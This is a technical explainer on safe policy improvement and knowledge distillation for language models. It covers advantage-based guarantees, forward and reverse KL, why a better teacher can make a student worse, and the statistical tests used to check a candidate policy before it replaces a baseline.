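# Guarantees that learning from outside models does not make a baseline policy worse

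## What "no worse than the baseline" means

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, with guidance from another, the teacher. The teacher may be a larger model, a specialist, or a copy of the student with access to something the student won't have in use, such as a worked solution. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) cover all of these arrangements and warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student once the student's text contains an error.

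A student model usually begins with abilities worth keeping, so researchers have looked for methods that follow outside guidance and guarantee that the trained model will do no worse than a baseline. The baseline is usually the student before the update or the system that collected the training data. This goal predates language models. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) had in mind a hospital or investment manager who has records from the current strategy and will not deploy an untested one without some assurance about its performance. But "no worse" can mean quite different things, and a method that meets one definition may fail another.

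### Policies, returns and advantages

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. At each step the decision-maker is in a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Actions affect later situations as well as the immediate reward, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* identifies as the difference from simpler choice problems. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return $R(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it is expected to earn from the start. Many papers also multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a little below 1.

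Some further quantities compare single states and actions:

- The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onward if $\pi$ acts.
- The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same, except that the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$.

Since $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values under $\pi$'s own choices, a policy's advantages over itself average to zero in every state. An action's advantage also depends on which policy chooses the later actions. For example, opening with a difficult proof strategy may be a good move only if the policy that continues can finish the proof.

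A language model fits this scheme closely. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) take the state to be the prompt plus all tokens so far (tokens are the word fragments a model produces) and the action to be the next token. The transition appends that token. The reward is zero until the end-of-sequence token, when it is a score for the whole response. The model is already a policy, because at every step it assigns a probability to each of some 32,000 to 128,000 possible tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Responses end, so this setting needs no discount. Han and Hu, like most writers on policy gradients, use "baseline" for a number they subtract from the reward to reduce noise, which is unrelated to a baseline policy.

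Guidance from outside can reach the student in several forms:

- **Logged data.** Another policy has left records of states, actions, rewards and next states. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train on such a fixed dataset with no further access to the environment.
- **Suggested actions.** The teacher names what it would do in a given state. DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, collects these suggestions in the states that the learner itself reaches.
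- **Token probabilities.** The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those the student did not choose. This needs access that commercial models rarely give. According to *EvoOPD* (2026), GPT and Gemini generally expose only text.
- **Value estimates.** The teacher, or a separate model, supplies a number for how good a state, an action or a finished response is.

Logged rewards and value estimates carry information about return, but a suggested token or a token probability only expresses a preference. We can't guarantee that following that preference does no harm unless something else connects it to reward.

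### The versions of "no worse"

"No worse than the baseline" can mean no worse in every state or no worse on average. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, call a policy an improvement over the baseline only if its value is at least as high in every state. Petrik and colleagues require only that the return, averaged over start states, does not fall. Suppose nine prompts in ten are arithmetic problems and one in ten is a question about drug doses. The baseline gets 60% of the arithmetic and 80% of the dose questions right, for a return of 0.62. A new policy gets 70% and 50%, for a return of 0.68. The new policy is better on average but much worse on dose questions. If dose questions exceed a quarter of all prompts, it is worse on average too.

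*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) presents conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that improves the return measured from a distribution of restart states that the designer chooses. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, the algorithm cannot also make every update improve the return from the start states that matter in use.

Most guarantees are also probabilistic. An unlucky sample can make a bad policy look good, so a guarantee based on data has a failure probability $\delta$. Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion in which the probability is over environments that are still plausible given the data, while Kakade and Langford's probability is over the samples their algorithm draws. It also matters how many updates $\delta$ covers. Kakade and Langford's covers the whole run, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, all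 updates improve the policy. If each of twenty updates instead has its own failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 64%.

Then there is the tolerance $\zeta$. Laroche and colleagues require

$$R(\pi) \ge R(\pi_b) - \zeta \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the baseline. This is what "safe policy improvement" will mean from here on. The size of $\zeta$ has to be read against the scale of the return; where the return is the share of correct answers, $\zeta = 0.05$ permits a loss of five percentage points. (Petrik and colleagues use the same letter for the opposite quantity, the margin by which the new policy is sure to win.)

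When each update is compared with the policy just before it, tolerances add up. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves for an idealised algorithm that each policy's return is at least that of the one before. With no tolerance, the last policy is therefore no worse than the original. With a tolerance of 0.01 per update, the return after twenty updates may be 0.20 below the original, even if every update meets the guarantee. Han and Hu describe a further complication in language-model training. The software that generates the text and the software that updates the weights can assign slightly different probabilities or get out of sync. The improvement guarantee then compares the new policy with the one that generated the text, which may not be the latest version in training.

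Nadjahi and colleagues argue that, when learning from a fixed dataset, methods that keep each new policy close to a reference policy are too cautious if the reference is always the original baseline. If the reference is instead updated during training, these methods end up with the same policy as unconstrained training on the estimated environment.

That estimated environment is behind the last distinction, and probably the one that does the most damage in practice. A learner with logged data can build a model of the environment and find the policy with the highest return in that model. Petrik and colleagues show that the true return of this policy has no guarantee of matching the baseline's. An older bound, which Kakade and Langford quote, shows how bad things can get. Suppose an estimate of the baseline's state values is off by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, and a new policy always picks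 the action that looks best under that estimate. Its value can then fall by up to

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, with an error of only 0.01, the possible loss is 0.18 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, which corresponds to looking about a hundred steps ahead, it is 1.98, which exceeds the whole scale, so the bound does not rule out any loss. With exact values the same procedure would improve at every round, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) attributes its misdirected updates to the approximation errors. To address this, Laroche and colleagues require the inequality to hold in every environment within a set around the estimate that is large enough to contain the true environment with high probability.

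### The performance difference lemma

Nearly every argument about staying above a baseline rests on one identity. Let $S$ be the baseline student and $\pi$ any other policy. Let $\pi$ act, and score each of its actions by $S$'s advantage. The expected total is exactly the difference in return:

$$R(\pi) - R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_S(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford. The proof takes a few lines; *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) has a version with a discount. By definition, an advantage is the expected reward plus the expected change in $S$'s state value:

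$$A_S(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_S(s_{t+1}) - V_S(s_t)\right].$$

When we sum this along a trajectory of $\pi$, every intermediate value $V_S(s_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The final state has value zero because no reward follows it. The sum is therefore the total reward minus $V_S(s_0)$. The total reward averages to $R(\pi)$ over $\pi$'s trajectories, and $V_S(s_0)$ averages to $R(S)$ over start states, so the sum averages to $R(\pi) - R(S)$.

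In a two-step example, a student answers a maths problem by first choosing whether to derive the answer or guess it, and then whether to check it or stop. The reward is the chance that the answer is right.

| State | Action | Student's probability | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | derive | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Start | guess | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| After deriving | check | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
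| After deriving | stop | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| After guessing | check | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| After guessing | stop | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The student's return is 0.5. Consider a new policy that always derives and then checks nine times in ten, so that its return is 0.9. The lemma gives the same gap of 0.4:

$$-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-0.4) = 0.4.$$

The first term is negative because an advantage assumes that the student carries on afterwards, and this student seldom checks its derivations.

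The consequence that matters for guarantees follows at once, and Schulman and colleagues state it. If the new policy's expected advantage is non-negative in every state, that is, if

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_S(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } s,$$

then no state contributes a loss to the sum, and the return cannot fall. The argument works from any starting point, so the new policy is no worse in every state as well as on average. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* proves this stronger form as the policy improvement theorem.

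The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Nadjahi and colleagues note. In the table, a policy that always guesses and then checks three times out of four meets the condition, with expected advantages of 0.1 at each step and a return of 0.7. The policy that derives fails it at the first step but has a return of 0.9. A method that requires non-negative advantages everywhere therefore excludes some good policies to ensure safety.

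The guarantee also requires the true advantages. If the estimate of each expected advantage can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, a policy that passes the test using those estimates may still lose up to $\varepsilon$ at every step, or $T\varepsilon$ over a response of $T$ tokens. With an error of 0.001 per token, the loss over 1,000 tokens could be as large as the difference between always being right and always being wrong. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that when advantages are estimated, it is typically unavoidable that some states will have a negative expected advantage.

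The states in the sum are a further difficulty. They are the ones that $\pi$ visits, and before $\pi$ has run nobody has data on how often it visits each. Schulman and colleagues substitute the states that the old policy visits and subtract a penalty for the mismatch,

$$\frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest advantage in absolute size and $\alpha$ is the largest share of probability that the update moves from some actions to others in any one state. This is expensive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty outweighs the largest gain the formula could credit as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds about half a percent. The authors themselves remark that the theory would force very small steps, and their practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a limit on the average change. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for text generation, the penalty in this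 form is infinite.

The lemma also has a reversed form, in which the gap between two policies equals a sum over the states that the weaker one visits, weighted by the action values of the stronger. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses this form, which suits a student that chooses its own actions while a teacher evaluates them.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When guidance comes as token probabilities, training needs a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it depends on the order of its arguments. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the two directions, for a teacher $T$ and a student $S$ in a given state, as

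$$\text{forward} = \sum_a T(a)\log\frac{T(a)}{S(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_a S(a)\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)}.$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree. Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no", the teacher gives each 50%, and the student gives "yes" 99%. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. If the teacher and student swap distributions, the two values swap too. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student rarely produces tokens that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights tokens by the student's probabilities, so it is large when the student often produces tokens that the teacher almost never produces.

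The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice from whether the student or the teacher writes the training text, though papers often conflate the two. Piskorz and colleagues varied them independently, along with the learning rate, while distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. Average accuracy was 71–73% in every combination with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The best result was almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text (72% against 73%).

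Many methods use only the token that the student produced, and take $\log[T(a)/S(a)]$ as the training signal. Song and Zheng explain that a positive value reinforces the token and a negative one suppresses it. In the first example above, a student that produces "no" receives a signal of +3.9, and one that produces "yes" receives −0.7. One-sided clipping operates on signals of this kind. Some methods use this log-ratio in place of the advantage in policy-gradient training. Like an advantage, it has a sign and a size for every token. But the lemma applies only to advantages, and a token can have a large positive log-ratio and a negative advantage for the student, because neither KL formula includes a reward.

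## Why a better teacher can still make the student worse

In distillation, a student can get worse while moving towards a better teacher. An exact copy would score as high as the teacher, but training proceeds in small steps and usually stops short of a copy, because the student is smaller or the budget runs out. A guarantee has to cover those intermediate students, and neither direction of the KL divergence provides one.

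### One step towards the teacher

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, analyse an idealised step in a bandit, which is a decision problem with only one state and one action to choose. They use the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much the probabilities change, not how much the model's weights do. With step size $\eta$, a step that reduces the reverse KL from student $S$ to teacher $T$ changes the probability of action $a$ by about

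$$-\eta\, S(a)\left[\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T)\right].$$

The KL term is the student's average log-ratio. So an action loses probability if the student overuses it, relative to the teacher, by more than the average, and gains probability otherwise. Multiplying each change by the action's reward $r(a)$ and summing gives the change in return:

$$R(S') - R(S) = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim S}\!\left(r(a),\ \log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)}\right) + O(\eta^2).$$

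The student's return rises if the actions it overuses tend to be its low-reward ones, and falls if they tend to be its high-reward ones. The formula does not include the teacher's own return.

Here is a bandit with three actions and $\eta = 0.1$. In the reverse-KL column, the new probabilities are proportional to $S(a)\exp(-\eta\log[S(a)/T(a)])$, which matches the formula above for small steps.

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio, student to teacher | After reverse-KL step | After forward-KL step |
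|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −2.30 | 0.085 | 0.091 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 6.40 | 0.426 | 0.546 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.35 | 0.499 | −0.35 | 0.489 | 0.364 |
| **Return** | | **0.35** | **0.50** | | **0.30** | **0.36** |

The teacher almost never takes the middling action, so the step sharply reduces the student's probability of taking it. The removed probability goes to the other two actions, mostly in proportion to the student's existing probabilities, and the student was seven times as likely to take the bad action as the good one. The covariance of 0.54 predicts a loss of 0.054, and the actual loss is 0.052.

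The teacher's near-zero probability of taking the middling action makes the effect large, but the student can get worse without it. In the bandit that Agrawal and colleagues use for their proof, the teacher takes that action 5% of the time. The teacher's return is 0.325 and the student's is 0.275, yet the student still gets worse.

In this example the damage is temporary. If we repeat the reverse-KL step, the return falls to 0.25 after three steps, passes its starting value at the eleventh and then approaches 0.50. So a student that can represent the teacher ends up better than it started if it trains for long enough, but one that stops within the first ten steps ends up worse.

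Forward KL does better here. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forward-KL step with a penalty on moving away from the current student produces a mixture of student and teacher, $(S + \eta T)/(1+\eta)$. In a bandit, the return of a mixture is the same mixture of the two returns, so any teacher with a higher return improves the student. Agrawal and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a small step gains $\eta$ times the gap between teacher and student, but their proof holds the distribution of states fixed. This doesn't matter in a bandit, which has only one state. In a response of a thousand tokens, however, changing the student also changes which states it reaches, and the proof doesn't account for that.

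### Advice that only the teacher can follow

When there are several decisions in a row, the analysis by Sabbaghi and colleagues gives the effect of a small forward-KL step as

$$R(S') - R(S) \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_t \sum_a T(a\mid s_t)\,A_S(s_t,a)\right].$$

By the performance difference lemma, the gap $R(T)-R(S)$ is the same double sum, except that the average runs over the states the teacher visits instead of those the student visits, which can reverse the sign.

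A two-step task proves that a better teacher can still make the student worse. The first action picks a safe or a difficult route, and the second decides success or failure. Suppose the student takes the difficult route 10% of the time, and succeeds 10% of the time on that route and 90% of the time on the safe one. The teacher takes the difficult route 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time on either route. The student's return is 0.82 and the teacher's is 0.90.

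For this student, choosing the difficult route has an advantage of −0.72, and the teacher recommends it nine times in ten, so the teacher's average advantage at the first step is −0.64. Further along the difficult route, the teacher's advice has an average advantage of +0.80, but the student gets there only one time in ten, so this adds only 0.08. The total is −0.56. A forward-KL step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the return from 0.82 to 0.77. If training continues and both decisions move towards the teacher at the same pace, the return falls to about 0.70 before it starts to rise. It passes 0.82 again only when the student has moved seven-eighths of the way to the teacher.

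A weak student may be unable to finish the routes a better teacher chooses. In an example from *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student succeeds 66% of the time and the teacher 94%, but a student that copies the teacher's choice of route perfectly and finishes each route with its own skill succeeds 24% of the time.

How close must the two be for the teacher's next token to be safe advice? *PAST* (2026) gives a sufficient condition. Let the teacher choose one token and the student write the rest. The gain over the student alone is at least

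$$\text{teacher's success} - \text{student's success} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},$$

where the KL divergence compares the teacher's whole continuation with this hybrid one. If the teacher would succeed 90% of the time and the student 50%, the bound guarantees a gain only when the divergence is below 0.32. Over 1,000 remaining tokens, that is 0.0003 per token. Teachers with something substantial to teach will rarely meet it, although failing a sufficient condition doesn't mean that the advice is bad.

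An obvious remedy is to add the reward itself to the training objective. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that this doesn't restore the guarantee. With weight $\lambda$ on the forward-KL term, the change in return from a small step is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[\sum_t\left(\sum_a S(a\mid s_t)A_S(s_t,a)^2 + \lambda\sum_a T(a\mid s_t)A_S(s_t,a)\right)\right].$$

The first part comes from the reward and is never negative. In the two-route task it is 0.148, against $-0.56\lambda$ from the teacher, so the student gets worse whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.26. If we replace the 10% and 90% with 1% and 99%, the threshold drops to 0.02. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove a lemma that for every fixed $\lambda$, there is a task with a better teacher where the combined update lowers the return. The task is chosen after $\lambda$ is fixed, and in either of the tasks above, a small enough $\lambda$ would have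 kept the student from getting worse. But choosing that $\lambda$ requires knowing the student's advantages, and with that knowledge one could weight the teacher's actions by advantage directly, as Sabbaghi and colleagues later do.

### How often the advice helps

These examples are constructed, so they don't show whether real teachers behave this way. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this on 512 responses to maths problems, written by a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In each response they replaced one of the student's tokens with the token the teacher rated most likely, then let the student finish alone. At the position where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. At random positions the figures were 6.9%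 and 8.0%. When the teacher was instead a copy of the student with privileged information, the results at the points of greatest disagreement were similar, with replacements helping in 9.0% of cases and harming in 9.6%.

The teacher's preferred token is often harmful, but we can't tell from the test whether it is harmful on balance. The rates of 9.6% and 9.8% are 49 and 50 of the 512 responses, and the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points.

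*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), by contrast, reports that teacher corrections helped. The teacher corrected a series of tokens, then stopped before the answer, and the student finished alone. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of corrections, by 0.10 to 0.11 percentage points for each. The two results are compatible, because an average gain of 0.1 points per token would be too small to detect in the smaller test without several hundred thousand responses. A series of corrections also avoids part of the two-route problem, because the teacher can help the student follow the route it introduced.

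In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores every token. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting update with the one that would raise the student's chance of success fastest. For each question, they sampled 200 responses from the student, then tens of thousands of continuations from points where it might have continued differently. They used these samples to estimate the student's chance of success after each candidate token and calculate the ideal update. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is +1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

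On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the average cosine was 0.027 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 0.026 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, with standard deviations between 0.83 and 0.91. Since a cosine can't go beyond ±1, a spread that wide means the distillation update was strongly right or strongly wrong at most positions. If every value were exactly +1 or −1, an average of 0.027 would mean the update was right at about 51% of positions.

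The cosine was higher on responses that ended in a wrong answer (0.044 and 0.058 for the two students) than on correct responses (0.011 and 0.001). Giving more weight to positions where the choice of token affects success raises the figures for wrong answers to about 0.1. So the teacher helps more where the student is failing, and its signal is close to noise where the student is already succeeding, which is where a baseline has the most to lose. Filtering by the size of the teacher–student divergence would not help much, because Armandpour and colleagues found that it correlated with the cosine at less than 0.05.

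A teacher's benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how well it continues a student's work. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), reinforcement learning made a teacher better at solving problems from the beginning, but raised its accuracy when continuing the student's partial answers by only 0.50 points, to 54.15%. Another version, trained on those partial answers, was better at continuing them but worse at solving problems alone.

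### Updates that miss their target

Even good advice from a teacher may barely change the student. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies the common variant that uses only the token the student produced. If the student gives a token probability $p$ and the token's signal is $A$, one update at a single state with learning rate $\eta$ changes that probability by at most about $2\eta|A|\,p(1-p)^2$. Suppose the teacher gives a token 50% and the student gives it 0.1%. The signal is strong, at 6.2, but the update changes the student's probability by at most about $0.012\eta$. This change happens only when the student samples the token, which is on average once in a thousand tries.

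A language model also uses the same weights at every position, so updates interfere with one another. When Zhang and colleagues updated on one position alone, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its signal, but in real training runs it did so only about half the time. In one batch, they traced much of the interference to the token that ends a response, which had a signal of −22.5 and accounted for 32% of the total influence that 200 selected positions had on each other. The update made the student less likely to end a response in its usual way without teaching it the teacher's way, and students with this mismatch later produced long, repetitive text.

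Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, examined a similar collapse with a Qwen3-4B teacher and an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and zero for the teacher's responses. The training curves looked normal throughout. Before training, the teacher's signal ranked the student's overlong, repetitive responses above the student's better ones, although the teacher rarely writes such text. This is likely because repeated text is easy to predict, so teacher and student predict it similarly and the student receives almost no penalty.

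Yet the student's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. The student is better than its baseline if the return counts only correct answers, and worse only if the return also penalises responses that never end.

### Noisy teachers

A teacher's score can also be misleading in the opposite direction. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that must match a clean expert it can't observe. At each step, the teacher follows the expert with probability $1-c$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution.

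If the learner has only a fixed set of the teacher's responses, the amount of data it needs can grow in the worst case like $(1-c)^{-H}$, where $c$ is the noise rate per step and $H$ is the number of steps. This is true even if the learner knows $c$ and the noise distribution. Intuitively, error-free responses become rare as $H$ grows. With 1% noise per token, only one response in 23,000 reaches 1,000 tokens without an error. If the learner instead writes its own responses and asks the teacher what it would do in each state, the amount of data needed grows only with $H^2$, because an error by the teacher no longer affects the rest of the response.

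In one experiment, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and produced only noise after its first error. Imitating the teacher's text failed completely, and so did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. A variant in which the student always wrote its most likely token reached perfect accuracy. In a second experiment, on school maths problems, Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved none of them. One version of their method still improved the student, so a teacher that scores zero can apparently still provide a useful training signal for the next token.

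Unlike safe policy improvement guarantees, this theorem bounds how far the student ends up below the clean expert. It therefore implies that the student is no worse than the baseline only when the expert's lead over the baseline is larger than that bound. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the expert. If the noise is unknown, the proof also requires that the expert always take the same action in a given state and that the noise be limited and spread over many actions.

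### Reward-consistent teachers

If the teacher's score is the wrong test, what is the right one? Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, call a teacher reward-consistent if the update it induces points in exactly the direction that raises the student's return fastest. For reverse KL on the student's own responses, this is true if and only if, for some positive number $\beta$,

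$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\frac{T(a_t\mid s_t)}{S(a_t\mid s_t)} - \frac{A_S(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}\right)\nabla\log S(a_t\mid s_t)\right] = 0.$$

The last factor is the change in the student's weights that makes the chosen token more likely. The teacher's log-ratio need not equal the student's advantage at every token, but the mismatches have to cancel out over the whole update. The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to have no mismatches, apart from a constant in each state:

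$$T^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,S(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_S(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This teacher is the student with its better actions made more likely, and it judges "better" by how the student would carry on.

In the three-action bandit, $\beta = 0.5$ gives a teacher with probabilities of 0.157, 0.694 and 0.149. Its return is 0.50, the same as the table's teacher. But the same reverse-KL step now raises the student's return from 0.35 to 0.37, instead of lowering it to 0.30.

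Building such a teacher requires knowing the student's advantage for every action in every state, and anyone who knew that could improve the student without a teacher. Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore approximate such a teacher. They train a single model both as the student and as a teacher that sees privileged information, reward the teacher for its own successes and penalise it for moving away from the student. They acknowledge that this combined update falls outside their guarantee. In their one run on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, plain distillation from a better-informed copy did make the student worse, cutting its success rate from 5.2% to 2.8%.

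## Testing a new policy before it replaces the baseline

When training makes a student worse, its developers can go back to the old version, provided they notice in time. The simplest guarantee therefore comes from testing a candidate on data not used in its training and adopting it only if it passes. Developers can train the candidate by any method and with any teacher, because the guarantee depends only on the test and requires no assumptions about the teacher's advice or the training steps. However, a reliable test can need a lot of data.

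### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed such a test for organisations that can't try out a candidate before adopting it. They have only trajectories, which are complete records of the states, actions and rewards that the current policy produced. The user picks a failure probability $\delta$ and a minimum return, normally an estimate of the baseline's. The algorithm then has four steps:

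1. Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate, the policy with the highest estimated return among those likely to pass the test. If data are scarce, consider only mixtures of the baseline with a new policy, which limits how far the candidate can fit noise.
3. Multiply the return of each test trajectory by an importance weight, the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the candidate $\pi$ to its probability under the baseline $\pi_b$:
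$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$
The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, although the candidate has never acted.
4. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it reaches the minimum, adopt the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

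The split keeps the error rate at $\delta$. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and adopted whichever passed, the error rate could be $2\delta$, and a search usually considers far more than two. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original limit on the error rate to $k\delta$ when the whole procedure is repeated $k$ times. The guarantee also depends on the chosen minimum. If the user underestimates the baseline's return when setting it, a candidate can pass and still be worse than the baseline.

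On Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, the strictest version of the test produced an improvement from 900 trajectories. A version that estimates the lower bound by resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its error rate can exceed $\delta$. With $\delta$ set to 5%, however, every version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time.

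These are short tasks. The importance weight has one factor for every step, so the data needed grow steeply with length. Suppose the baseline always chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses them 60:40. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows as $1.04^T$, and the number of trajectories needed grows by roughly the same factor, which is 1.5 for ten steps, 50 for a hundred and about $10^{17}$ for a thousand. At a thousand steps, a typical trajectory has a weight of around one in a billion, and the estimate depends on very rare trajectories with enormous weights. The data almost certainly don't include these, so the estimate is too low and the baseline usually stays. This method is therefore safe but useless for a candidate that differs even slightly from the baseline at every token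 of a long response.

### How many test problems it takes

Developers of a language model can usually test a candidate policy by running it, which a hospital can't do. They give it new problems and score each finished response with a verifier, an automatic check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. This method needs no importance weights, and the length of the responses no longer matters.

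Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of problems. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over $n$ independent problems exceeds the true average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the baseline's score is already known, and the candidate scores two percentage points higher on the test. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the developers need about 3,700 problems to conclude that the candidate is better. If they test 20 candidates on the same problems and keep the best, each comparison may use only a twentieth of $\delta$, and they need about 7,500 problems. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so 1,000 candidates need about 12,400 problems. It grows much faster as the gain shrinks, quadrupling each time the gain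 is halved.

But with 3,700 problems, a candidate whose true gain is exactly two points will fail the test about half the time, because its measured gain will fall below two points that often. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the chance of missing a real improvement, for the case where the baseline's score is also unknown and both models answer the same problems. The difference in score then ranges from −1 to 1, twice as wide as before, so the test needs four times as many problems.

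| Requirement, at $\delta = 0.05$ | Test problems |
|---|---|
| Known baseline, observed gain of 2 points | 3,700 |
| The same, for the best of 20 candidates | 7,500 |
| Known baseline, observed gain of 1 point | 15,000 |
| Known baseline, true gain of 2 points, passes 90% of the time | 13,200 |
| Unknown baseline, true gain of 2 points, passes 90% of the time | 52,800 |

The last figure is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the differences. Two versions of a model give equally good answers to most problems, and those ties don't help determine which is better. An exact paired test uses only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and checks whether the candidate wins more of them than expected from a fair coin. If the candidate alone solves 6% of problems and the baseline alone solves 4%, about 2,100 problems give the candidate a 90% chance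 of passing.

The choice of test can decide whether a system improves at all. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Ma and Wu on a simple robot-pushing task, with 2,000 episodes per stage. A test based on the range of the scores accepted no updates, while a paired test accepted 31.6% of the same updates. In separate runs, though, the robot learned better when it adopted every update than when it used either test. The paper also reports a case where testing helped. A robot system reached 73.8% when it adopted a new policy only after verifying an improvement, compared with 65.8% when it updated on a fixed schedule.

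Wu and colleagues applied the paired test to an image classifier, using 25,000 random draws from a pool of held-out images for each candidate. The first candidate was right where the current model was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so it replaced the current model. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points better on the data used to select it. On the new draws, it was right where the current model was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so Wu and colleagues kept the current model.

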